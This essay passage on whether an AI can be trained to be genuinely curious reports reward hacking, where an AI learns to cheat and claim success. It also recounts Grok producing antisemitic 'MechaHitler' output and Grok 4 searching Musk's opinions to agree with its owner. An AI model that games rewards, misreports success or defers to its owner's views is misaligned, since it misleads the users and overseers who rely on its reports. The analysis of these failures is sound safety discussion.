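On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel raised a related worry with Musk, that an AI rewarded for solving problems may learn to cheat and claim success. Musk replied that "Reality is the best verifier," because a technology has to work when tested and an AI can't fool physics. Such tests are a good check on whether an AI's beliefs are true, but they don't reveal why the AI wanted to know. Earlier in the interview, Patel had mentioned physicists who made discoveries under the Soviet and Nazi governments. Musk said that people trapped in such a system will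 do physics within it without necessarily believing in it. If so, successful research is weak evidence of the researcher's motives, and the same would apply to an AI that gets rewarded for research.

### What Grok's failures show

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the broader claim that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI, whether for truth, obedience or anything else. They cite Grok's behaviour in 2025 as evidence. After xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried to fix this by changing the system prompt, and complained that the problems lay in the underlying model.

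Another fault of Grok 4 was that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when a user asked what it thought about a controversial subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the company's explanation that the model inferred it ought to agree with xAI or its owner. xAI responded by adding an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis".

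These failures are good evidence that instructions can have unintended effects, but weaker evidence about curiosity, because no published document shows that xAI trained Grok to be curious and failed. The new instruction seems to have worked, by xAI's account, although Yudkowsky and Soares regard such fixes as awkward patches that don't change the model's motives. The behavior of the Claude agents on the simulated island fits this view of instructions in one respect, since they did much the same range of things without the file that called them curious.

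Yudkowsky and Soares add that good behaviour in a weak system is a poor guide to what a much more capable one would pursue. Our ancestors' appetites led them to healthy meals on the savannah, and the same appetites lead people to Oreos now that factories make them. This may be true, but it means that Grok's failures support the argument while years of good behaviour from a similar model would count for little against it.

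The claim can still be tested. It would be doubtful if developers could repeatedly and correctly predict, before training a system, what it would pursue in situations unlike its training. Tools that read an AI's objective directly from its network would also count against it. Musk says his company is working on "debuggers" that could trace a mistake to individual neurons and to the stage of training that caused it, but he described them as still to be developed.

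A designer can also avoid relying on training to produce the desire to learn. Aslanides wrote the formula for information gain into his agent, which searched for plans that scored well on it. He didn't have to reward the agent for looking curious and hope that this made it want to learn. MAX, the planner that explored a chain of 50 states, did something similar with trained models of its surroundings. A designer could in principle attach the same kind of search to a much larger world model.

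The objective would then be defined exactly, but the agent would have to estimate it. If the estimate comes from disagreement among a few networks, their disagreement about noise can draw the agent to a television. The method also doesn't carry over easily to the systems that companies sell. Training shapes their policies, and they don't have to calculate any reward when they act, so a precisely defined reward may not guide them in a new environment, as the Mario agent's failure on the night level showed.

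The lack of customers also makes the engineering harder. Alexander points out that an AI trained to follow orders is useful now, so developers can find its faults in ordinary commercial work while it is too weak to do much damage. He doesn't see how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. Its developers would have far fewer chances to learn what kind of curiosity they had produced before the AI became powerful.
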